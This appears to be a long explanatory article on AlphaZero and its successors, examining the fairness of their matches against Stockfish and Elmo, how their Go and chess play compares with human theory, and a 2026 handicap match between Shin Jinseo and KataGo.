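Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the separate versions with one network that takes both players' ratings into account. They compared it with the older programs on three groups of players:

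| Players | Stockfish | Leela (self-taught) | Maia (1900 version) | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9% | 40.0% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.3% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Master | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

The Stockfish column shows a search limited to a depth of 15 moves, counting each side's move separately, and the Leela column shows the strongest version tested.

The gap between Leela and Maia-2 falls from about 12 points for the weakest group of players to 6 for the strongest. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from human mistakes that a strong program would avoid. The gap for the strongest group is similar to the 5.3-point gap between the human-trained and self-taught Go networks in predicting professional moves, although the games and test conditions differ.

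Stockfish makes it harder to use the figures to measure human influence. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe its evaluation as a set of rules developed by human experts, yet it matches fewer human moves than Leela, which learned from its own games. Building human knowledge into a program does not necessarily make its moves more human, so a low match rate does not prove that a program learned without people.

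A perfect score is also the wrong standard for Leela's 40 to 48%, because even networks designed to imitate people fall well short of it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes players' ratings as part of its input and predicted the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast online games. On the same positions, Maia-2 reached 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%.

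Some of the missing information, such as how much time the players have, is not on the board. In November 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* described a network that also receives information about the players' time. On a new set of 1.49 million positions, it beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was in severe time trouble. Shuffling the timing information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Maia-3 was also at a disadvantage in time trouble because it had not trained on moves made under those conditions. AlphaZero's self-play has no equivalent of this time pressure, because the program runs 800 simulations for every move.

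## Checking the matches against Stockfish and Elmo

To show that AlphaZero had reached top strength without human games, DeepMind had to test it against strong opponents from outside its own training. For chess it chose Stockfish, an open-source program with human-designed evaluation rules. Stockfish looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change its choice of move. Stockfish 8 had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs, beating Houdini 5 in the final 54½ to 45½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 9*.

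### The 2017 chess match

In the match that Silver and colleagues reported in December 2017, AlphaZero and Stockfish played 100 games from the normal starting position. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only 3 of its 50 with Black.

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives the lead that a score of s implies:

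lead = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

For 64%, that is 400 · log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points.

Each program had one minute per move and could not compute during its opponent's turn. Stockfish ran on 64 parallel threads, with 1 GB of hash memory for storing and reusing its results for positions. It had no opening book, which is a stored collection of good opening moves. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

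Silver and colleagues wrote that they chose the settings to match computer chess tournaments. But the 2016 TCEC final gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and a program could use more of that time on some moves than on others.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement published by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*. He had four complaints about the conditions:

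- **Time.** Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them. With a fixed minute per move, that work was useless.
- **Memory.** Romstad thought the hash memory was far too small for 64 threads. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions a minute, so 1 GB allowed only about a quarter of a byte for each.
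- **Threads.** Nobody had tested Stockfish much with so many threads.
- **Version.** Stockfish 8 was a year old.

Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He did not say that Stockfish would have won.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top chess players, called the match "dishonest". Klein reported in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that his main objection was Stockfish's lack of an opening book. Nakamura said that even God "could not beat Stockfish 75 percent of the time with White" without handicaps. AlphaZero scored 75% with White, but it won only half of those games. Nakamura still thought AlphaZero would have won a fairer match, but by a smaller margin.

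Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, pointed out that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book. Each of its 44 million training games began from the same position as the match games.

The published games support the complaint about openings. In two of the ten games, the programs reached the same position after White's 16th move, and Stockfish had moved a bishop to f6 on move 11 in both. Grandmaster Miguel Illescas (2018), in *The AI of Google Learns Chess and Defeats Stockfish*, calls that move a serious mistake and says any opening book would have given the right one.

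Repeated openings also make the match a smaller test than it appears. Kai Laskos, a regular on the computer chess forum TalkChess, gave an extreme example in which both programs always play the same way, and one of them wins with White and draws with Black. That program scores 1½ points out of every 2, or 1,500 after 2,000 games. The match contains only two different games, even though the number played makes the result look very precise.

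Laskos did not accept every objection, however. In *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs* on TalkChess, he called it "a bit silly" to complain about the time control after a score of 28–0. He had a point, since poor time management would probably make Stockfish lose some games but not leave it without a win.

### The 2018 rematch

DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018 and published it in *Science* that December. It used the time control of the TCEC final and gave Stockfish much better conditions:

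| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | None | Yes |
| Opening book | None | None |
| AlphaZero's result | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
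| Score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Implied lead | 100 Elo points | 52 Elo points |

Endgame tables give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) lists the memory and the tables among the new conditions.

AlphaZero's measured lead over Stockfish fell by almost half between the 2017 and 2018 matches, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the games were independent, the 2017 score would be consistent with a lead of 68 to 134 Elo points and the 2018 score with a lead of 44 to 60. DeepMind changed the time, memory, threads and endgame tables together, so the effect of each change is unknown. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted.

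The conclusion that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish 8 still held, and the evidence for it was better than in 2017. AlphaZero won almost 26 games for every one it lost. Its unbeaten record in 2017 had never meant much, because a program that loses 6 games in 1,000 has about a 55% chance of losing none in 100.

An Elo lead of 52 points also means something different in chess than in Go because, as Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws compress the scale. Without draws, a player with that lead would lose about 43% of games, whereas AlphaZero lost 0.6% of its games against Stockfish.

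DeepMind also played a match against the newest Stockfish available on 13 January 2018, a development version close to Stockfish 9. Pete reports that the results were almost the same as against Stockfish 8, so Stockfish 8's age explains little of AlphaZero's success in the main match.

### Giving Stockfish a book

In another match, Stockfish used an opening book called Cerebellum. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, explained the choice in a post quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). DeepMind expected critics to find a bad line in any book it picked, so it chose one that Stockfish had generated.

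A program that always follows the same opening book would soon repeat its games. For the first 30 moves, counting each side's move separately, DeepMind therefore had AlphaZero pick at random among the moves whose expected score was within one percentage point of the best. Silver and colleagues say this avoided duplicate games but caused some of AlphaZero's losses.

AlphaZero still won the match by a large margin. Pete noted that Stockfish, with the book, finally won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. But AlphaZero won more of those games too. A forum member estimated the following percentages from DeepMind's chart:

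| Stockfish playing White | Stockfish wins | Draws | AlphaZero wins | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a book | 1% | 95% | 4% | 48.5% |
| With a book | 9% | 73% | 18% | 45.5% |

On these estimates, the book led to fewer draws but lowered Stockfish's score with White. Lai, posting his personal views on TalkChess as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, speculated that AlphaZero's varied moves might have taken Stockfish out of its book early. Because DeepMind introduced the book and the random moves together, the match doesn't isolate the book's effect.

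Laskos objected that the variety consisted only of moves AlphaZero already rated highly. He wanted Stockfish to choose from a range of book openings while AlphaZero played its best moves. Lai replied that critics would then have called the book moves weak and the match unfair to Stockfish, and that DeepMind had chosen to weaken AlphaZero instead.

### Starting from set openings

Organisers can also make both programs start from the same opening positions and play each position from both sides. This removes the advantage of a better opening book and guarantees some variety.

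DeepMind started games from the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61%, which corresponds to a lead of about 78 Elo points. In 2018, the programs played 400 games from each opening, and AlphaZero came out ahead in all 12. The forum member who read the chart put AlphaZero's total score at about 59.5%, slightly higher than in the main match.

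These results count against the idea that AlphaZero won only because it had trained so much from the starting position. But it had also often played the popular human openings in training.

The 50 openings from the 2016 TCEC final were a harder test, because AlphaZero would not normally have chosen many of them. DeepMind played 100 games from each opening. AlphaZero won this match too, but estimates of its margin differ. The forum member estimated a score of 57%, or 49 Elo points. Laskos read the chart as 17% wins, 75% draws and 8% losses, which gives a score of 54.5%, or 31 Elo points. He considered this match the only chess result with properly varied openings.

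AlphaZero's lead may have narrowed because many TCEC openings give one side a clear advantage, rather than because AlphaZero was weaker in unfamiliar positions. Suppose AlphaZero would score 60% from balanced openings, but half the openings are so one-sided that the favoured side always wins. If the programs play each of those openings once from each side, they both score 50% in those games. AlphaZero's total score then falls to 55%, and its measured lead falls from 70 Elo points to 35, even though neither program's strength has changed.

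A set opening can matter a lot. In one of the published losses, AlphaZero lost in 22 moves with Black. The set opening had already made it accept a pawn and open a file for White's attack on its kingside.

### Comparing TPUs with ordinary processors

Nakamura also complained that AlphaZero ran on a "Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. The supercomputer description fits AlphaZero's training, which used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, but not its matches. Romstad thought it highly misleading to say that AlphaZero learned for four hours without mentioning the training hardware.

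Even in the matches, the two programs ran on very different machines. Stockfish runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and can't use TPUs. AlphaZero's machine had four TPUs and 44 CPU cores, but Lai said most of the cores were idle during play.

*AlphaZero*, the public announcement of the results by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), compared a first-generation TPU's speed to a Titan V's, a graphics processor anyone could buy. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, a report for the chess site ChessBase, Albert Silver (2018) put a $1,200 consumer card at almost the same level. Four such cards are expensive for a hobbyist, but they are not a supercomputer.

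People who accepted these facts still disagreed about whether the match was fair. In TalkChess' *Alphazero news* (2018), one critic estimated that AlphaZero's hardware was equivalent to giving Stockfish 100 cores instead of 44. Laskos thought the two sides were fairly matched. The question has no single right answer, because programmers could equalise price, electricity use or calculations per second, and each choice would produce a different match.

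DeepMind's experiments with thinking time are more useful here than any comparison of chips. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time. Cutting a program's time to a tenth has much the same effect as running it on a machine a tenth as fast, so a hardware advantage of two or three times, as the critic estimated, can't explain AlphaZero's win.

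Silver and colleagues also point out that with a tenth of the time AlphaZero searched only about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. This ratio reflects how selective AlphaZero's search was, but it can't be used to compare computation, because running a large neural network on a position takes far more work than applying Stockfish's evaluation rules.

### Choosing the opponent

DeepMind chose the opponent as well as the conditions. Stockfish was a reasonable choice, since it had won the 2016 TCEC and Chess.com's 2017 computer championship. DeepMind reported no matches against Houdini or Komodo, which were close rivals.

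By the time the *Science* paper appeared, Stockfish 10 was out, and TalkChess members rated it about 112 points above Stockfish 8. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 was 52 points, which suggests that Stockfish 10 was about 60 points stronger than AlphaZero. But Stockfish's gain was measured mostly in games against similar programs, and Laskos argued that such ratings do not predict results against AlphaZero. He guessed that Stockfish 10 would be slightly stronger from a normal range of openings. Kaufman thought the two might be about equal if each had roughly $20,000 of hardware.

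Lai pointed out jokingly in a post on TalkChess (2018) that DeepMind could not have tested AlphaZero against a program that did not exist when it finished the paper. Still, the matches cannot support claims about later versions of Stockfish. The exact ranking matters less for the question of learning without human games, because AlphaZero had clearly reached the level of the best chess programs, whether or not Stockfish 10 was slightly ahead of it.

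### Shogi and Go

Elmo won the 2017 world championship of the Computer Shogi Association. Like Stockfish, it uses alpha-beta search. In its 2017 match against Elmo, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. Its score of 91% implies a lead of about 400 Elo points, four times its lead over Stockfish in chess.

Elmo had one minute per move, 64 threads and 1 GB of hash memory. Shogi programmers criticised the small memory, as critics of the chess match had. They also questioned DeepMind's use of a setting called NoEnteringKing, which switched off the special rules for games in which a king reaches the far side of the board. Tournaments have these rules because a king there is very hard to trap. Other critics thought that Elmo was already out of date or that the rule for resigning was unsuitable.

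Under the better conditions of 2018, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, so its lead did not shrink as it had in chess. It won 98.2% as Black, which moves first, and about 84% as White, assuming it played half its games with each colour. It also won by a wide margin at the faster pace of the 2017 championship, and against another strong program, Aperyqhapaq. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero won 46% of the games. The criticised settings may have affected individual games in 2017, but they can't account for a lead this large.

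In Go, AlphaZero scored 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 2018, which implies a lead of about 78 Elo points. The match AlphaZero won 60–40 in 2017 is consistent with a true winning rate of about 50% to 70%. The 2018 match was ten times as long and narrows that range to between 58% and 64%.

In its announcement, DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero as the strongest Go player known, but that description better fits the version trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues reported no match between that version and AlphaZero, so AlphaZero's 61% win rate against another version of AlphaGo Zero does not show that it was the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

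### What outsiders could not check

DeepMind ran all these matches itself and did not release AlphaZero. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) objected that nobody else could test the results, and that all ten chess games published in 2017 were wins for AlphaZero. Nakamura said a program the public could not use "just isn't legit".

In 2018 DeepMind released 210 chess games and 100 shogi games, including some that AlphaZero lost. McGourty counts 110 chess games from the main match and 100 from the TCEC openings. The chess matches total more than 12,000 games, so DeepMind published fewer than 2% of them. It released none from the matches against the newer Stockfish or against Stockfish with an opening book, which forum members wanted to examine for repeated openings.

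Lai said the team and the journal's reviewers had selected the data that supported the paper's main claims. He explained that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems to release easily. The team had instead published its algorithms in enough detail for others to build their own version, and he hoped that Leela would soon let the public run such tests. A working copy could show that the method was sound, but not confirm the exact score of 155 wins to 6.

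### A checklist for reading a match

1. **Calculate the score and the Elo lead yourself.** Count each draw as half a win, and look at wins and losses separately. ChessBase gave the lead in the 2018 rematch as 104 points, twice the correct figure.
2. **Count the different games.** A thousand games tell you little if the programs keep repeating the same openings.
3. **Look for the opponent's normal settings.** Its developers will know how much time and memory it needs, and tournament rules offer an independent standard.
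4. **Check the exact version of each program.** A famous name may refer to an old release or to a version with less training.
5. **Find out who chose the openings.** If the programs start from set positions, each should play both sides, and one-sided positions will make the lead look smaller.
6. **Look for a test with unequal time.** If a program still wins with a tenth of the time, a small hardware advantage can't explain its success.
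7. **Ask what outsiders can repeat.** If they can't run the program, see whether the published games include losses and how the researchers selected them.

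## Comparing self-taught Go with human Go

Match scores show which program is stronger but not how it plays, so people had to study AlphaGo Zero's games to find out whether it had learned a different kind of Go. DeepMind released 80 of them in four sets, one of training games and one each of games against AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Michael Redmond, a professional with the top rank of 9-dan, reviewed many of them for the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2017). He had also been reviewing an earlier AlphaGo's games against itself, so he could compare AlphaGo Zero's habits with those of its predecessors.

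### From capturing stones to a balanced game

Silver and colleagues published three fast self-play games to show how play changed during the three-day run. After 3 hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of life and death (which groups of stones can permanently avoid capture), influence (the effect of stones on the empty areas around them) and territory. After 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles and a complicated ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a stone at the same spot.

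The table places these games among other events in the run. The number of games assumes a steady pace.

| Hours of training | Self-play games so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 million | The program captures greedily |
| 10 | 0.7 million | A weak corner move is the favourite |
| 19 | 1.3 million | Play shows life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 | 2.5 million | The program's rating passes AlphaGo Lee's |
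| 47 | 3.2 million | An invasion at the 3-3 point is the favourite corner sequence |
| 70 | 4.8 million | The program plays a balanced game with a complicated ko |

The program probably learned capturing first because it learned from game results. Between two weak players, a large capture often decides the game, so even a crude network can learn to associate captures with winning. Influence helps only many moves later, and only if the player can use it. The program learned ladders, which people learn early, only much later in training, so its order did not entirely match the human one.

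The three games are illustrations that DeepMind's researchers chose and described. They show that the program's play came to include ideas that people have names for, but not how the network represented those ideas.

### What the joseki timeline measures

Most games of Go start in the corners, where a player needs the fewest stones to surround territory. Over centuries, players worked out sequences of corner moves, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. Serious students memorise many of them.

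Silver and colleagues looked for joseki in AlphaGo Zero's training games in two ways. They recorded when each of five sequences that professionals use first occurred in self-play, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same. They also recorded which corner sequences were most common at different stages, which shows the sequences the program favoured rather than just those it had found.

All five human sequences appeared, and luck is unlikely to explain this. If a joseki has ten moves and a program picks each at random from 20 sensible ones, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. The whole run had only about 20 million corners in which to play them. To reach a particular sequence, the program must already have favoured many of the moves in it.

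The five joseki are good evidence that parts of human theory follow from the rules of Go and not just from tradition. But five examples can't show what share of the known joseki the program found or kept using, so they don't show how much of human theory it rediscovered.

The program's preferred corner sequences changed during training. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak corner move. At 47 hours, the most common sequence was an invasion at the 3-3 point, which professionals also play. Later, the program discovered and came to prefer a new variation of this invasion. Jon Fildes, a DeepMind spokesman, told Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the program had learned to prefer a series of joseki variants "that were previously unknown".

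AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee's rating 11 hours before the 3-3 invasion became its favourite, and it adopted the new variation even later. It therefore did not need that variation to become stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol.

A favourite sequence may also be only slightly better than the alternatives. Redmond expected the difference in winning chances between two candidate moves in AlphaGo's openings to be extremely small. A program that always plays its most visited move can choose the same move every time because of such a difference. The last favourites might also have changed with more training. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in November 2017 that DeepMind had stopped the experiment before finding the program's limit because it needed the computers for something else.

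### One corner sequence, move by move

The early 3-3 invasion is the best-known corner sequence associated with AlphaGo. Players name corner points by their distance from the two edges, so the 4-4 point is on the fourth line from each edge. A stone there influences the corner but leaves room for an opponent to invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner.

In this lower left corner, Black (B) starts with a stone at D4. White (W) invades at C3, Black blocks at D3, White extends to C4, and Black extends to D5:

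```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  B  .  .
4  .  .  W  B  .  .
3  .  .  W  B  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .
   A  B  C  D  E  F
```

When White invades a corner early in the game, White takes the corner and Black gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers traditionally told White to wait, because the corner is worth a modest number of points, while a wall on a nearly empty board can help Black in every later fight nearby.

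A common textbook continuation made the wall even stronger. White played D2, Black blocked at E2, White connected at C2, and Black closed the gap at E3. White's corner became safer, but Black's wall no longer had a weak point at the bottom.

In the version that players learned from AlphaGo, White invades much earlier and leaves out that exchange. Black's wall keeps its weak point, and White can move on to another part of the board sooner. Gaining time matters because early moves are valuable, which is why White receives 7.5 points of komi for moving second.

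The network produces only move probabilities and a value, so any verbal explanation of its moves is a human interpretation. One plausible reason is that a wall is worth less against an opponent who is good at reducing the area in front of it. Suppose the invasion gives White 10 points and the wall would help Black surround 20. White loses 10 points on the exchange if it can't interfere, but gains 2 if it can later hold Black to 8.

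Redmond's description of AlphaGo Zero fits this explanation. In the American Go E-Journal's *Columns* (2018), he observed that the program takes territory first and then reduces its opponent's *moyo*, a large area that a player has outlined but not yet secured. The explanation also means that an early invasion can be right for the program but wrong for a weaker player. Joel Sanet, a reader who wrote to the E-Journal in September 2017, thought AlphaGo's new 3-3 joseki made sense but advised people not to invade early until they could read the rest of the game to the end.

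### Novelties from before AlphaGo Zero

Sanet's letter appeared five weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. That September, Redmond also discussed AlphaGo's variation of the early 3-3 invasion, in a game an earlier version had played against itself. The early invasion therefore can't be credited to removing human games. The variation that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer after 47 hours is a better candidate for a result of that change, but DeepMind's description means only that people did not know the variation. AlphaGo Master might still have found it in training.

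The most famous new move came even earlier, when AlphaGo Lee played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone from the side nearer the centre. It was on the fifth line from the edge, higher than people usually play a shoulder hit. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, called it beautiful and said, "It's not a human move", according to the Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017). An Young-gil, an 8-dan South Korean professional, called it "rare and intriguing".

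Fildes compared AlphaGo Zero's new joseki to move 37, citing both as examples of AlphaGo's creativity. But AlphaGo Lee, which played move 37, had started from human games. Move 37 is therefore evidence that a program can learn human habits and then go beyond them, using search and self-play to find moves that its human examples would hardly ever suggest.

AlphaGo Master also played in new ways. Redmond said it used large corner enclosures (pairs of stones that loosely claim a corner) and emphasised the centre. He said people had wanted to play this way but were afraid to because it was weak in territory. Master's games showed them how to make it work. In its 60 online games against professionals, which ended in January 2017, Master sometimes played elsewhere instead of answering an opponent's approach to its corner stone.

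Press reports from the time can make it harder to tell which programs learned from human games. AlphaGo Master, which played the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, was first trained on human games, although self-play may have supplied most of its later training. The American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* described it that month as "self-trained".

### Differences in style

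AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero shared a network design, a learning algorithm and a tree search, but Redmond saw clear differences in how they played. Master built large frameworks, while Zero showed "a strong bias for territory" and often jumped into Master's frameworks to destroy them. In February 2018, he called one of these reductions "quite spectacular" in the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI*. He also noticed that the smaller, three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, when playing Black, often opened on the 3-3 point, which secures a corner at once but gives little influence over the centre.

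Master's initial training on human games is one possible cause of these differences. But Master also had handcrafted input and rollouts, and two runs of the same method might produce different styles of play. The published games do little to separate these causes. Redmond found essentially two openings in the 20 games between the programs, one when Zero played Black and the other when Master did. Games with the same opening were identical for about 20 moves.

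The repetition bothered him because Master had varied its openings against people, starting on the 3-4 point in about a quarter of its online games as Black. He wondered whether AlphaGo Zero had really played the same version of Master. Whatever the reason, 20 games with two openings provide much less evidence about opening style than 20 games with different openings would.

AlphaGo Master was first trained on human games, but it played in ways that professionals had avoided, so this early training evidently did not keep its style human.

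In one self-play game from before AlphaGo Zero, White was leading and the game seemed headed for a peaceful endgame. By move 121, White had given away about 20 points in a trade that Redmond did not expect, and the fighting that followed put ten groups in danger. Human players also make trades, but they seldom give up so much local profit when they have a comfortable lead. We can't tell from this game whether the trade was good, because the same program played both sides.

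**Simplifying when ahead.** Redmond saw AlphaGo Master simplify in its games against professionals, "closing up shop" when it appeared to evaluate its position as winning. He had the same impression of one of its games against AlphaGo Zero, but wondered whether Master had misread a 60-move sequence and was not winning. The win/loss reward encourages any program trained with it to simplify when ahead, which can produce slack endgame moves, whether or not the program learned from human games.

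**Seeking complications.** The same family of programs also gave the opposite impression. According to the American Go E-Journal, Redmond saw a "bias for complications" in a September 2017 discussion of an AlphaGo self-play game in which White allowed a dangerous ko. The impression may have depended on the opponent. Slashdot's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* quotes Will Lockhart, who co-directed a documentary about Go, as saying that AlphaGo seemed to march inevitably to victory against Ke Jie, while its games against itself were like "people sword-fighting on a tightrope".

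Much of a program's apparent style may therefore come from its opponent. A much stronger player soon gets ahead and can then simplify safely, while two equal players have to keep fighting. A fair comparison with human style would require games between equally matched people and games between equally matched programs, preferably from the same openings.

### Did it confirm human theory or overturn it?

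In a commentary published alongside the AlphaGo Zero paper on 18 October 2017, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association wrote that the program's openings and endgame methods "have converged on ours". This suggested to them that people had not "been on entirely the wrong track". They found some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious", but thought watching it play felt more like watching a strong human than a computer calculating.

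DeepMind emphasized the new ideas more. Silver and colleagues wrote that within days AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered much of human Go knowledge and also found strategies that provide new insights into the game. Fan Hui also emphasized novelty in his reaction to move 37, although he was describing an earlier program.

Redmond's comments fall between the two and varied from game to game. He thought Master had made a neglected style respectable and that Zero's overall plan was relatively easy to understand. On 10 November 2017, he looked at an unfamiliar joseki in a self-play game from before Zero and said, "I'm going to say it's a bad move", though he acknowledged that he might change his mind.

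Ke Jie, the best human player, tried Master's own moves against it in one of the online games that ended in January 2017, as Redmond pointed out in the American Go E-Journal. He was already borrowing from AlphaGo nine months before Okun and Jackson wrote.

That makes their word "converged" harder to interpret. By October 2017, professionals had been studying AlphaGo's games for more than a year, and Redmond said that Master was still affecting how they played. Some of the agreement between AlphaGo Zero and current human openings could have come from people adopting AlphaGo's moves. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero independently discovered human sequences is strongest for those that were standard before 2016.

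Corner sequences and endgame techniques are mostly local, so players can expose mistakes in them relatively easily by reading ahead, and centuries of play had given people plenty of chances to correct them. The value of a wall, or the right time to leave a corner, depends on the whole board and on how well both sides play afterwards. Human players had less reliable evidence for these judgements, and the AlphaGo programs surprised them most in this area.

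### Professionals copy the programs

In 2018, Redmond reported that AlphaGo Zero's opening techniques had become quite popular among some young professionals. This is an expert's impression, since he did not count games, but it suggests that the program's moves were useful to people who could not search as deeply.

Go players were never able to practice with AlphaGo Zero itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, Andrew Jackson expected strong Go apps to reach the market soon, change how people train and make cheating easier. KataGo is one of the programs that followed.

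### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, KataGo played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won 2–1, but he received a two-stone handicap in every game.

| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

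Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The report put the value of the two stones at about 17 points.

After the heavy loss reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), Shin changed his approach and tried to protect his lead. In game two, he chose the "flying dagger", a long joseki named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It settles a large part of the board early and leaves the opponent less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening, but Shin said the pressure grew in the middle game and at one point he thought he was losing. He won the game and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

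KataGo began the deciding game with a different opening. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a calm game in which both sides concentrated on territory, as Shin had planned. At move 80, Shin began an attack that gave him a large framework from the upper side to the centre, which he turned into territory. He then checked the score repeatedly and played the endgame cautiously, so the top-ranked human player also simplified when ahead against a program.

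The same report says Shin began that game with a lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. That percentage makes sense for two players of a program's strength, but it does not predict how a person will do when defending the lead. Shin had lost game one with the same two stones. In the games he won, KataGo still recovered roughly 13 of the points it had given him in game two and 6 in game three. Shin's safe play probably explains some of that recovery, because he too needed only to win, not to keep his full margin.

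PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits Shin's two-stone handicap from its headline, which changes the meaning of the result. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo without a handicap. Shin's match shows that the best human player can sometimes hold a two-stone lead against a strong self-play program that has 20 seconds per move.

The result was still better than people in the Go world expected. KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals two stones, and many thought a single win would be a success for Shin. But three games are too few to show whether two stones are now enough. If Shin's chance of winning each game were 25%, he would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time.

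## Comparing self-taught chess and shogi with human play

Before AlphaGo, no Go program could challenge a professional on even terms, so people compared AlphaGo's play with their own. But in chess, programs had been beating world champions for 20 years when AlphaZero appeared, and strong players already trained with them. Someone who calls AlphaZero's chess unusual may therefore mean that it differs from human chess or from that of earlier programs.

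Those earlier programs relied on handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish 8 scored each position on features that people had chosen, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. Silver and colleagues list some of these features, including the point values of the pieces, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A move can differ greatly from Stockfish's play and still look familiar to a grandmaster.

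AlphaZero searched more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 60,000 chess positions a second compared with about 60 million. Silver and colleagues called this "arguably a more humanlike approach". That is fair relative to Stockfish, but no person examines 60,000 positions a second.

### Openings

DeepMind started some of its test matches from 12 human openings, including the English Opening, the Queen's Gambit, the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez, and also used them to check what AlphaZero had learned. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 by itself and played them frequently in training, although the share of games that began with each one changed over time.

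Playing an opening once proves little, because random moves can also produce it. The English Opening is just one of White's 20 possible first moves. The Ruy Lopez takes five specific moves, three by White and two by Black. A program moving at random would play it in about one game in 10 million, or about four times in 44 million games, the number AlphaZero played. Playing an opening often is much better evidence, because it means self-play came to favour those moves.

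The results in shogi were more mixed. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move. The less-played opening might be worse than people think, or the two might be about equally good, in which case chance could have decided which one the program settled on.

### A sacrifice that took 20 moves to pay off

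In the last of the ten games published in 2017, AlphaZero, playing White, won despite being behind on material for most of the game. The table gives the material count at five moments, using the piece values that beginners learn (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen).

| After move | What has happened | AlphaZero | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | AlphaZero has given up a pawn | 37 | 38 |
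| 19 | Stockfish's king has captured a knight | 30 | 34 |
| 30 | Stockfish's queen has captured another pawn | 25 | 30 |
| 35 | Each side has lost a bishop and a rook since move 30 | 17 | 22 |
| 39 | AlphaZero has won a rook | 8 | 8 |

The first pawn opened a line for a bishop and let a knight advance towards Black's king. People already knew this idea as the Polugaevsky Gambit, named after a Soviet grandmaster. AlphaZero played it in three of the ten published games.

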